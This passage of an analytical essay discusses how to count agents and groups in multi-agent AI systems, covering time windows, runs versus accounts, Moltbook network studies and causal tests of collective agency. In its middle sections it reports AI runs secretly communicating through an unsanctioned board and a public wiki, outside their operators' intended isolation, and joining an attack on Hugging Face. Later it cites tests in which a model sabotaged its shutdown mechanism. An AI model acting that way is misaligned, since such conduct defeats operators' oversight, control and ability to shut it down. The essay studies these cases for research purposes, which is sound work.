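Beck and Ramstead's method is the only one of the three that an analyst could realistically run on an ordinary message log. The analyst must first convert the log into a series of measurements for each agent. For the twelve-message log, these would have to include who wrote to whom, because every agent takes part in two messages in each half and message counts alone would not show the regrouping after minute 6. The analyst must also decide whether silence is a measurement of zero or a gap in the data. If it is a gap, the labels of quiet agents will soon become uncertain. The method is computationally manageable because the amount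 of computation per round grows only in proportion to the number of agents and the number of time steps.

Biehl's criterion requires the probabilities of whole histories, which a single log cannot provide because it records only one history. Even the ten runs that Alisch and colleagues made of the same world would be far too few to estimate these probabilities directly. With a good model of how the agents behave, an analyst could still test a few small patterns.

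Doubrovinski's test can't be run from a log alone, however long the log is, because two systems with identical logs can contain different individuals. But the operator of an AI system may be able to run a limited version of the test by saving the system's state, editing one team's memory and replaying the run with the same random numbers. If the operator tries sixteen different edits, it takes four bits to identify one of them. A later team has received all four bits of the disturbance if its state is enough to identify the edit, and only two if its state narrows the edit down to four possibilities.

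## Counting the agents in multi-agent AI systems

A person or a fish is an obvious unit to count, but an AI system has several possible units. One language model can have thousands of runs at once, a run can post under several names, and a run can end and leave notes for a later run. An analyst has to decide what counts as a unit, and what counts as contact between units, before choosing a time window.

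### Models, runs and accounts

The number of agents on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents launched in January 2026, varies widely depending on which ones are counted. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, report about 2.6 million registered agents. By 8 February, only 38,830 accounts had written a post and 18,285 had written a comment. On that day, 8,420 accounts wrote or received a comment.

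The count also depends on how the data are collected. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) covers 30 days of activity but records 11,874 accounts, fewer than had posted in the first 12 days, presumably because the crawler reached only part of the site. The data also contain 9,019 handles on X, the social network that human owners use to claim their agents. The ten accounts whose posts drew the most discussion all list the same handle. This may be an artefact of the platform's data, but if it is accurate, an analyst who counts owners would count these ten agents as one.

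In July 2026, about 1,200 runs of OpenAI models communicated over five days through an unsanctioned message board. They were among tens of thousands of runs that OpenAI had launched for a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes about 95% of the runs to one internal OpenAI model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. The board therefore had two participants if each model counts as one agent, and about 1,200 if each run does.

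Names do not reliably identify runs. Runs on the July board chose their own names, often after their assigned task, and Wijk and colleagues at first took one run's name for a phase of a project. On 13 July, one run reported that it had accidentally posted as another. At least 19 runs then adopted a way of signing messages to prove who had written them, but they signed only 429 of about 63,000 messages. The investigators could trace most of the rest to particular runs because OpenAI gave them transcripts, which an outside analyst would rarely have.

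*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a largely dormant German programming wiki, which they used as a message board. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Several runs could have shared such a name, and one run could have used several names, so the number of names sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of runs.

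For most questions about groups, a run is the best unit because each run has its own task and working memory. Counting models is more useful for questions about shared flaws, since every run of a model has the same ones. Public data often show only accounts, so the result is a count of accounts, which may differ greatly from the number of agents.

### Runs that start, end and hand over

The run that started the July board passed its notes about ten hours later to a new run with the same task and a much larger budget. Both were active at the time and wrote to each other, so counting them as one continuing agent would erase a real contact. It is safer to count each run separately and record handovers as their own type of link.

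Two runs of the same model with the same task may begin almost identically, but their histories diverge as soon as they receive different messages. By Doubrovinski's test, they would count as two as long as a disturbance to one cannot reach the other. Resets are harder to classify. Some runs on the July board lost part of their working environment partway through, and some kept backup notes on the board to help them continue. If a run keeps its task and memory after a reset, it makes sense to treat it as the same unit.

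The list of units should also change as runs start and end. If ended runs stay on the list, every later snapshot will include them as lone units, and the system will seem to be splitting up. But if each window includes only the runs active during it, a longer window can have more components, because it takes in more runs and each run without contacts counts as a component. The proof that a longer window never adds components doesn't apply, because it assumes a fixed list of units.

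### Messages, files and assignments

The July board also shows how much the definition of contact matters. Wijk and colleagues counted several kinds of activity, and these figures cover the period up to 13 July:

| Type of record | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages, excluding files | about 63,000 |
| Messages aimed at particular runs | 24,778 |
| Messages coordinating work | 3,810 |
| Files | 5,161 |
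| Database entries that hold pieces of those files | 972,978 |

At most about two in five messages create a link if contact requires a particular recipient. If a post instead counts as contact with everyone who could read it, almost any two runs on the board are linked, and all the groups merge into one. Each file was split across an average of about 190 database entries, so counting every entry as a contact would give one shared file as much weight as about 190 messages.

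Assignments produce a different network, because they pass from a coordinator to the runs that take on the work, and often from those runs to others. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had at some point received work that originated with the same coordinator. A network of assignments could therefore group two runs that never exchanged a message. It would be suitable for studying who directs whom, while messages aimed at particular runs are better for finding teams whose members communicate with each other.

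### Links through a shared store

A message board or shared folder can also link runs that are never active at the same time. After 13 July, another set of runs rediscovered the board and adopted the signing method that earlier runs had left there. In such cases, only the earlier runs can influence the later ones.

When one run reads an item that another run wrote, the analyst should date the link between them to the reading, because the reader may not have existed when the item was written. If the writer had ended before the reading, the two runs should not count as members of the same group when the link forms. The link is then better evidence of descent, meaning that a later group inherited something from an earlier one. The extended version of L-modularity can represent such delayed links.

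Most public records don't show what agents read. Mukherjee and colleagues approximated this for Moltbook with 31 snapshots of the site's feeds, taken about ten and a half hours apart, which show what an account could have seen but not what it saw. Similar behaviour isn't reliable evidence of reading either. On the July board, two runs seem to have invented personal inboxes independently, about five hours apart, before others began to copy the idea.

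Posts stayed on the German wiki after most of the activity there had ended. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates the first posts to 24 May. Agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, activity dropped to zero on 22 June, and a final burst on a different topic followed on 1 and 2 July. If every edit to the same wiki counts as contact, an analyst using a single window for the whole period would count one group. With daily windows, the analyst has to decide whether the July burst, which followed more than a week without activity, was the old group returning. The change of topic suggests a new group, unless the names or contents of the posts connect the two.

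### Daily and pooled networks on Moltbook

Li and colleagues built a network for each day of Moltbook's early activity, linking each commenter to the accounts they replied to. The daily network grew from 19 accounts on 28 January to 23,262 on 4 February. The next day it shrank by nearly half, to 12,373 accounts, yet the number of comments rose from 395,906 to 437,684. Whether the community appears to have shrunk or grown that day therefore depends on whether one counts active accounts or comments.

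Even a one-day window is too long for counting components on this site. On 4 February, accounts had an average of up to 13 partners each, which in a random network would put nearly all of them in one component. A few very active accounts make this worse by connecting others that have no direct contact. Two accounts wrote about 18% of the 1.84 million comments in the full dataset, so any count of groups is worth repeating without them.

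To find out whether the site had lasting leaders, Li and colleagues ranked accounts by PageRank, a score that gives more weight to comments from accounts that rank highly. The top accounts' share of the total score fell sharply after the first few days. The researchers also found fewer than ten "supernodes" each day, which they defined as all the accounts above the largest gap in the ranking. That low number is weak evidence, because the largest gap in such a ranking is usually near the top. The supernodes also changed from day to day, which is stronger evidence.

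Pooling several days of data into one network can make an account that was prominent only briefly look like a leader. The account eudaemon_0 received the most comments over the full period that Li and colleagues studied. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, it received 3,191 comments on three posts, 2,489 of them on a single post. A network of the whole record would show the account as a major hub, while a series of daily networks might show one popular discussion.

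Pooled networks do contain groups. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) combined all the comments available on 2 February into one network of 17,417 accounts. They divided it into groups by maximising modularity and compared the result with randomly rewired networks in which every account kept its number of links. The real network had much higher modularity, and its groups were more equal in size. Differences in how much accounts comment therefore cannot explain the grouping.

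However, shared topics might explain it. Everyone who comments on a post gains a link to its author, and accounts that follow the same forum will keep meeting there. Random rewiring removes this pattern along with any teamwork. A stricter comparison would move comments only between posts in the same forum. Groups that remained distinct would then reflect more than a common interest. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports prominent hubs and clustered neighbourhoods about five days after launch, but few accounts replied to those that had written to them. If a group requires contact in both directions, many of these groups may disappear.

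### Groups defined by a shared target

Mukherjee and colleagues define a group by what its members act on. They count a coordination episode when at least k agents comment on or upvote the same post or comment within Δ minutes. They merge overlapping windows on the same target into one episode. With k set to 5 and Δ to 10, they found 5,479 episodes on posts. On average, an episode involved about nine agents and lasted four minutes.

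Lengthening Δ can change the number of episodes in either direction. Suppose k is 3 and three agents comment on a post at minutes 0, 4 and 8. A five-minute window finds no episode and a ten-minute window finds one. If six agents instead comment at minutes 0, 1, 2, 9, 10 and 11, five-minute windows find two episodes, but ten-minute windows overlap and merge them into one. The published counts also move both ways:

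| Minimum number of agents (k) | Episodes at Δ = 5 | Episodes at Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7,485 | 5,010 |
| 5 | 3,040 | 5,479 |
| 7 | 3,211 | 2,058 |

The figure of 5,479 is hard to explain. A longer window should create more new episodes when k is high, because large sets of agents are less likely to fit in a short window, yet the count rises at 5 and falls at 7. The same setting also gives the largest increases in engagement and visibility, out of line with the other five settings. The figure may come from a different calculation, so the default count needs checking before anyone relies on it.

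The definition of Δ is also ambiguous. The text refers to actions within Δ minutes, but the formula includes actions up to Δ minutes before or after a given moment, a window twice as long.

The choice of accounts matters as much as Δ. When Mukherjee and colleagues excluded accounts linked to the running of the platform, the number of coordinated posts in their comparison fell from 5,479 to 2,375. Many episodes may also be crowds that gathered around a popular post. In an episode, several agents act on one target at about the same time. To show that they form a lasting group, an analyst would need to find the same agents together on other targets more often than expected by chance, given their overall activity.

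### The July board at four window lengths

No one appears to have published a count of groups on the July board at different window lengths, so the expectations below are inferred from the published account. Contact here means a message aimed at a particular run.

| Window | Groups it would probably show | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | Pairs exchanging a question, an answer or an assignment | Slow replies fall in a later window |
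| One hour | Small teams, including runs with the same task | Slow teams break up, while coordinators join separate teams |
| One day | Workstreams of dozens or hundreds of runs | A change of project during the day disappears |
| Whole record | One network of about 1,200 runs | Runs that were never active together appear connected |

There were about 200 such messages an hour on average, or three or four a minute, so a one-minute window would contain only a few pairs, and nearly all the other runs would be alone. It would also be sensitive to timing errors, because the investigators had to reconstruct when individual actions in the transcripts happened.

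Within three hours of the board's first message, 53 runs had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours the number of runs had risen to 76. Some runs with identical tasks formed teams, and hourly windows should often detect these teams. But one run took about five hours to reply to another that seems, from its name, to have had the same task. With hourly windows, that pair would look like two unconnected runs.

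An hour may also be close to the window length that gives the most groups. If 500 runs were active, 200 messages would give each run an average of at most 0.8 partners, and the number of groups in a random network is highest when that average is 0.69. This comparison is rough because traffic varied, the same pairs wrote to each other repeatedly, and coordinators wrote to many different runs.

Daily windows would better identify the large workstreams of 9 and 10 July, in which dozens or hundreds of runs with different tasks cooperated. But they would be misleading for 11 July, when the share of active runs involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, rose from about 20% early in the day to more than 90% later. A single snapshot of that day would probably show one dominant group and hide the separate workstreams that came before it.

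The window's start time matters on 12 July. A large share of the runs, including the project's main coordinators, ended together at about 01:30. A window from midnight to midnight would still show those coordinators at the centre of the network, although they were absent for more than 22 of its 24 hours. Starting the window at 02:00 would remove them. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the runs ended, but the runs came from two batches with different starting times, so an outside cause seems more likely than the group deciding to disband.

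The mass ending could also break a group's lineage. If more than half of the group's members ended and no new ones joined, matching at an overlap of 0.5 would record the death of the old group and the birth of a new one, even if the survivors continued the same work.

Even the size of the largest project depends on the period measured. About 700 runs took part in it at some point. Around 11 July, when runs were joining rapidly, 533 runs were active on the board, and more than 90% of them took part in the project. Over the whole record, the runs that interacted form one group of about 1,200. Counting each lone run as a component would give tens of thousands of components, because most of the runs that OpenAI launched never used the board.

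The investigators estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of the runs' activity on the board, an unusually complete record. The descriptions of teams and workstreams are less certain because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and they warn that this may have exaggerated how well the runs coordinated.

### A causal test for acting as one agent

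The members of a detected workstream may not act as one agent. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose counting a group as a collective agent if treating it as a single decision-maker with a goal correctly predicts what it will do, including after someone changes part of the system.

The test compares two causal models. The detailed model has a variable for each member's action and each relevant outcome. It also represents the mechanism behind each variable, meaning the rule that determines its value. For a decision, the mechanism is the member's policy, which may change when payoffs or other members' policies change. The simpler model replaces the members with one group-level decision. The analyst then checks four things:

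1. A translation turns detailed actions and outcomes into group-level ones, and a second translation does the same for changes to the mechanisms.
2. For every change the translation covers, including no change at all, the two models must give the same probabilities for the group-level outcomes.
3. In the simpler model, the group must respond rationally to some goal in every situation. The usual standard is a best response, the policy with the highest expected payoff given everything else.
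4. The group's policy must differ between at least two situations.

The last requirement is necessary because anything is rational if all outcomes satisfy its goal equally well. Without this requirement, a rock would count as an agent.

A learning system made of an actor and a critic passes the test. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. When someone changes which actions lead to reward, the critic's predictions change and the actor's choice follows, even though neither has the reward itself as its goal. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a simple one-step version of the pair can be accurately modelled as a single agent that maximises reward.

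They also prove that a group cannot meet the fourth requirement if every member has a fixed policy, which stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms, and the simpler model loses no information about the group's inputs. Contact between members is therefore not enough. For example, one program might translate documents while another checks them, and the two might exchange messages every minute. If the operator starts to reward short translations instead of accurate ones and neither program changes its behavior, they are not responding as an agent with a goal would.

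For language models, this result depends on whether the analyst counts the prompt and memory as inputs to the policy or as part of it. A running model's weights usually stay fixed, but its prompt and memory change. The policy stays fixed during the run if they are inputs, but a message about a new goal can change it if they are part of the policy. The analyst has to state which definition the test uses.

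Moltbook provides evidence that AI agents can have a lot of contact with little influence on each other. Li and colleagues compared the posts an account wrote before and after it commented on another account's post. On average, the later posts were no closer than the earlier ones to the content of the post it had commented on, and the results largely overlapped with those for randomly chosen posts from the same day. This rules out only influence on what an agent posts about, and an agent could change its plans without changing its usual subjects. Contact is also not necessary for coordination, since Riedl's number-guessing teams coordinated without any messages.

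A shared goal is not enough either. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents with the same payoff. They do best if both choose option 1, but they can get stuck on option 0, where neither gains by switching alone. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick option 1. The pair therefore fails the test if each agent makes a best response to the other, but passes if each assumes the other will adapt.

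The test can also measure degrees of collective agency. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries that each vote on a level of pollution. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. The baseline in the table assumes that the changes have no effect.

| Voting rule | Error when countries are agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
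|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise total benefit, with payments that reward honesty | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The population is the same in all three cases, so the difference comes from how each country turns preferences into decisions. The median-vote result is the most informative. The first rule, adding up the citizens' benefits, was certain to fit because it produces exactly the kind of formula the model assumes for a country. With a random decision-maker, a country may pursue one citizen's goal perfectly well, but nobody can predict whose.

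Some behaviour on the July board looks like the pursuit of a common goal. Hundreds of runs switched to one project within hours, and some put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the others. But nearly all the runs came from the same model and many had similar problems, so they might have responded the same way to the same news without being one agent. One run that was a leading coordinator of the earlier workstreams also seems to have lost interest in the largest project when the project turned up nothing useful for its own plans.

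Like Doubrovinski's test, this one requires more than a log. The operator would have to replay some runs with different goals or payoffs and check whether the whole group adjusts as a single agent would. The voting study used 1,000 such changes to fit its model and another 500 to test it, which would be expensive with long-running AI agents. The test also assumes that members' policies have reached equilibrium, so it does not describe how a collective agent forms or breaks up.

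### A reporting checklist

"The system contains three agents" is impossible to interpret without the choices behind it. Another analyst could check a statement such as "hourly windows contain an average of three groups of two or more runs, where contact means a message to a named recipient". A full report of a count should include:

- **Unit:** whether it is a model, a run or an account, and how the analyst matched names to runs.
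- **Coverage:** the period, the number of units, and any known gaps, such as private channels, deleted posts or missing records of reading.
- **Contact:** which events count, whether they have a direction or weight, and how the analyst treated files, assignments, automated posts and messages to everyone.
- **Shared stores:** whether reading an item counts as contact with its author, and whether the link dates from the writing or the reading.
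- **Lifespans:** the rules for runs that start, end, reset, hand over their work or are copies of one another.
- **Windows:** the length, stride, starting time and time zone, with counts for several lengths and starting times.
- **Grouping:** the method and its settings, whether lone units count, and how much the result changes between repeated runs or without the most active units.
- **Type of count:** the number in one window, the average per window or the number of distinct groups in the record, with the matching rule if groups persist between windows.
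- **Comparison with chance:** what the analyst shuffled or rewired, what stayed fixed, and how many groups the altered records contained.
- **Individuality:** which test the analyst applied, and how many groups passed, failed or went untested.

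## Whether there is a correct number

Two analysts can agree about every message in a log, report all their choices, and still count different numbers of groups because they use different time windows. One response is that each system has its own time scale, so one window is right and counts from the others are wrong. Another is that each window measures a different relation between the units, so several counts are true at once. The choice of window may also depend on the purpose of the count.

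### One right window

The strongest evidence for a correct number is a count that stays the same across a wide range of time windows. Suppose 100 AI agents work in 25 fixed teams of four. Teammates write to one another every few minutes, and nobody writes to another team. Any window from about ten minutes up to the whole record gives the same 25 groups. A one-minute window gives a different count, but only because it misses most of the messages, so it is reasonable to call 25 the correct number and the one-minute count an error.

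The count is flat because messages take minutes while membership never changes. Ladyman similarly argues in *Patterns All The Way Up* that, in science generally, we can often treat levels of description as separate because their processes run at very different speeds, as with the interactions between muscle cells and the movements of a running animal.

Now suppose that the teams re-form every hour, always with members from the same department of 20. Ten-minute windows still show 25 teams, but windows of a day or more show five departments. The curve has two flat stretches, and nothing in the record makes either number more correct. *A supervised approach to time scale detection in dynamic networks* points out that daily and weekly scales are both natural for people, so records of human interaction may well show the same pattern. Even the random-contact model of de Meijere and colleagues has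 two characteristic window lengths.

A system can also have no flat stretch at all. Suppose 64 agents form 32 pairs, and partners write to each other every minute. Every two minutes, a message links each pair to a second pair. Every four minutes, a message links each of these sets of four to another, and so on up to a message every 32 minutes between the two halves of the population. If each link repeats at regular intervals, and we average over all starting times, the number of groups is:

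| Window length (minutes) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of groups | 21.3 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1 |

The count roughly halves each time the window doubles, until only one group is left. The counts for the china-1 influence campaign had no flat stretch either. Therefore, only some systems have a right window.

### Several true counts

In the department example, 25 teams are working together this hour, and there are five pools from which teams form. Both counts are correct, just as a building can have five floors and 25 rooms. Ladyman defends a general version of this idea, that what exists depends on the scale of the description. In *Counting (on) large language models*, Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) propose four levels of analysis for counting language models, partly by analogy with software.

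An analyst can still lose messages or miscount, but the danger is that no choice of window could make a count wrong. Any window, however arbitrary, gives a true statement about who was in contact during it. For example, the count of one group for the whole twelve-message log is wrong only if the analyst takes it to mean that information could have passed between any two agents.

Ladyman's stricter standard requires a real pattern to be indispensable to generalisations that predict and explain. The teams meet it because they predict who will write to whom in the next few minutes, and the departments because they predict who might work together tomorrow. A one-hour window that straddles a reshuffle mixes two sets of teams. Its groups predict the next few minutes less well than the teams do, and tomorrow no better than the departments do.

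Under this requirement, several counts can be true while many others are poor. Ladyman gives the example of the Earth's tectonic plates, whose number depends on how geologists define a plate, although everybody agrees about the major ones.

### Letting the purpose decide

In *What are the true clusters?*, Hennig (2015) distinguishes two aims in dividing data into groups. A "constructive" aim is practical, such as simplifying a large data set, and the groups need not reflect any real difference. A "realist" aim is to discover structure that exists whether or not anyone looks for it.

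The best window can depend heavily on its purpose. *A supervised approach to time scale detection in dynamic networks* compares windows on several tasks, using phone data from the Reality Mining study. The best window for detecting when the network changed scored 0.945 out of 1 on that task, while the best window for inferring an unknown attribute of each person scored only 0.340 at detecting changes. The window chosen for detecting changes did nearly as well as the best one at inferring attributes, scoring 0.961 against 0.983.

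Two people with different purposes may need different counts without disagreeing. An operator who wants to pause every team needs the count of 25, and an accountant who divides annual costs between departments needs the count of five. They can still disagree about whether a window suits its stated purpose, but they can settle that by testing the window, as in the phone data.

Disagreements are harder to resolve when everyone has to use the same number. If a law charges a fee for each group of agents, the company will prefer a count of five and the tax office a count of 25. They cannot settle this by checking the log, because they disagree about what the law should charge for.

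Choosing a purpose also doesn't determine the number of groups. Biologists may agree to define species by interbreeding, but they still have to discover how many species there are. Hennig adds that their evidence is often indirect. Two populations of one species that live far apart may be less alike genetically than a biologist would expect. An analyst with a realist aim is in the same position and has to rely on flat stretches and successful predictions.

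Hennig's standard for a good classification is that other people can agree it is legitimate and useful, even if it is not the only one. That seems right for groups of agents too, as long as the analyst states the purpose before seeing the counts. Otherwise the analyst can easily pick a purpose that gives the number they prefer.

### Counting by goals instead of contact

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose counting AI agents for legal purposes by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. They call the link between an AI's action and a responsible human "thin" identity, which does not require a count of agents. Holding the AI itself liable requires "thick" identity, which means dividing AI systems into durable units with stable, coherent goals.

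They explain why goals matter with a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one deters neither, and the law has to treat them as a single agent. The twins could talk equally often either way, so a record of their contact would not distinguish the two cases.

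Experiments may offer some evidence about where one AI agent ends and another begins. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt warned that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. But the warning also makes the shutdown sound more serious, which could explain the result even if the models have no concern for copies.

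Counting by goals removes the need to pool messages in a window, but coherence still depends on the period considered. An agent that buys shares every morning and sells them every afternoon seems to reverse its goal at noon, but over a week it consistently pursues a profit. An agent with a new task every day may be coherent for a day but look aimless over a month. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) defines an agent's identity as whatever stays the same over time, and adds that this depends on the level of abstraction used to pick out the agent.

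The best reply is that goals are dispositions, which an agent has at a given moment even if observers need time to discover them. An operator could test coherence without waiting for a month of behaviour by saving an agent's state, giving many copies different choices, and checking whether their decisions fit together. But each copy still needs some time to act, and the test cannot show whether tomorrow's agent, with a different task, is the same one. Arbel and colleagues need to know this because they require durable units.

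Their legal solution mostly avoids the question. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run, with a digital key that authorises its actions. AIs need money and computing power to pursue their goals, so those in control have a reason to share the key only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps whose AIs have conflicting goals should eventually run out of resources. A court could then count A-corps without knowing how many AIs each contains. This count would work for liability, but it depends on competition having had time to remove the A-corps with internal conflicts. Until then, one registered A-corp might contain several agents with conflicting goals.

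### Minds, personas and conversations

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which parts of a language model's activity would belong to the same mind, if the model has one. They draw on research into persona vectors. A persona is a stable character, such as the helpful assistant, that a model can adopt again in other conversations. Persona vectors are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, and pushing the activity along one of them changes the model's behaviour in almost every context.

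They consider three views serious candidates. The table applies each view to an invented set of 100 conversations with one model. In ten of them, the model drifts once from the assistant persona to one that claims to be conscious.

| What counts as one mind | Number of minds |
|---|---|
| The model's activity in one conversation | 100 |
| A stretch of one conversation with the same persona | 110 |
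| The mechanisms behind a persona, across all conversations | 2 |

To count stretches, researchers must decide when a persona has changed. The model's position along a persona vector fluctuates from one token (a word or part of a word) to the next, so they average it over each reply. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that personas occupy regions where a model tends to settle, so small fluctuations do not produce a new mind. If so, the count should stay the same over a range of averaging periods. They report partial evidence for three such regions: the assistant, an "evil" persona and the one that claims to be conscious.

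In Beckmann and Butlin's experiments on Qwen 3 32B, the model's position along the main persona vector seemed to reflect the user instead of its own persona while it was reading the user's messages. If we count moment by moment, the persona therefore disappears whenever the user writes. Beckmann and Butlin prefer to say that it persists, because the model is ready to resume it. They also edited the stored traces of the persona from earlier replies. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials before the edit and a "language model" in all ten afterwards. These preliminary results suggest that something carries the persona from one reply to the next, which is a better reason to count one mind than the replies' resemblance to each other.

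### Measuring scale without tracking individuals

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) forecasts the number of AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence. Shiller considers measuring total computation, which avoids deciding where one individual ends and another begins. The main forecast instead counts individuals by the role they play for users, not by hardware, so one model on one cluster of chips that acts as a virtual friend to 100 people counts as 100 individuals. The forecast based on uses has a median of about 250 million digital minds in 2035.

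Shiller also weights each kind of system by its hours of activity per year and by a score for how many of the traits it has and to what degree. These weights change the ranking considerably. The most numerous kinds include characters in simulations, many of which would exist only briefly or intermittently. After weighting, virtual friends and robot pets dominate the median forecast.

Measuring hours of activity avoids having to decide whether a later agent continues an earlier one, because ten agents that each run for an hour contribute the same total as one agent that runs for ten hours. But the total still depends on whether ten runs that work together for an hour count as ten agents or one. The trait scores also involve time, because they include consistent goals and a stable personality across interactions.

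### Whether a group that lasts minutes can be an agent

Strangers who lift a car off an injured cyclist may act together for less than a minute. They share a goal, divide the work and adjust when the car slips. If that is enough for agency, a group can be an agent even if it exists only briefly. AI agents can also fit many more exchanges into a minute than people can.

Goal-directed processes inside a language model can be shorter still. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Claude wrote a line of verse ending in "rabbit". A representation of that word was active before the line began and guided the choice of the words leading up to it. They regard this as similar to an intention, though it lasted only one line. They also report Jonathan Birch's argument that the only plausible conscious subjects in a language model are the hardware that runs it and the even briefer calculations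 that each produce one token.

However, some things can exist only over a stretch of time. Ladyman notes that the pressure of a gas is an average over a short time. Similarly, a group cannot show that it is pursuing a goal until it has had a chance to respond to an obstacle. Shiller argues that consistency over time is part of what it takes to have preferences that matter. Another worry is practical: without a minimum duration, the briefest groups will dominate any count of distinct agents.

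These arguments support a minimum number of responses better than a minimum number of minutes. An analyst might require a group to adjust to 20 changes before calling it an agent. A team of AI agents that responds in two seconds could qualify in 40 seconds, while a committee that takes a day to respond would need 20 days. The number 20 is arbitrary, but fast and slow groups would have to meet the same requirement.

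Some purposes require a longer minimum lifetime for other reasons. Arbel and colleagues want to deter AI agents with penalties, which is difficult if an agent ceases to exist before a court can act. For that purpose, the minimum depends on how quickly courts act, regardless of how quickly the agents respond to one another.
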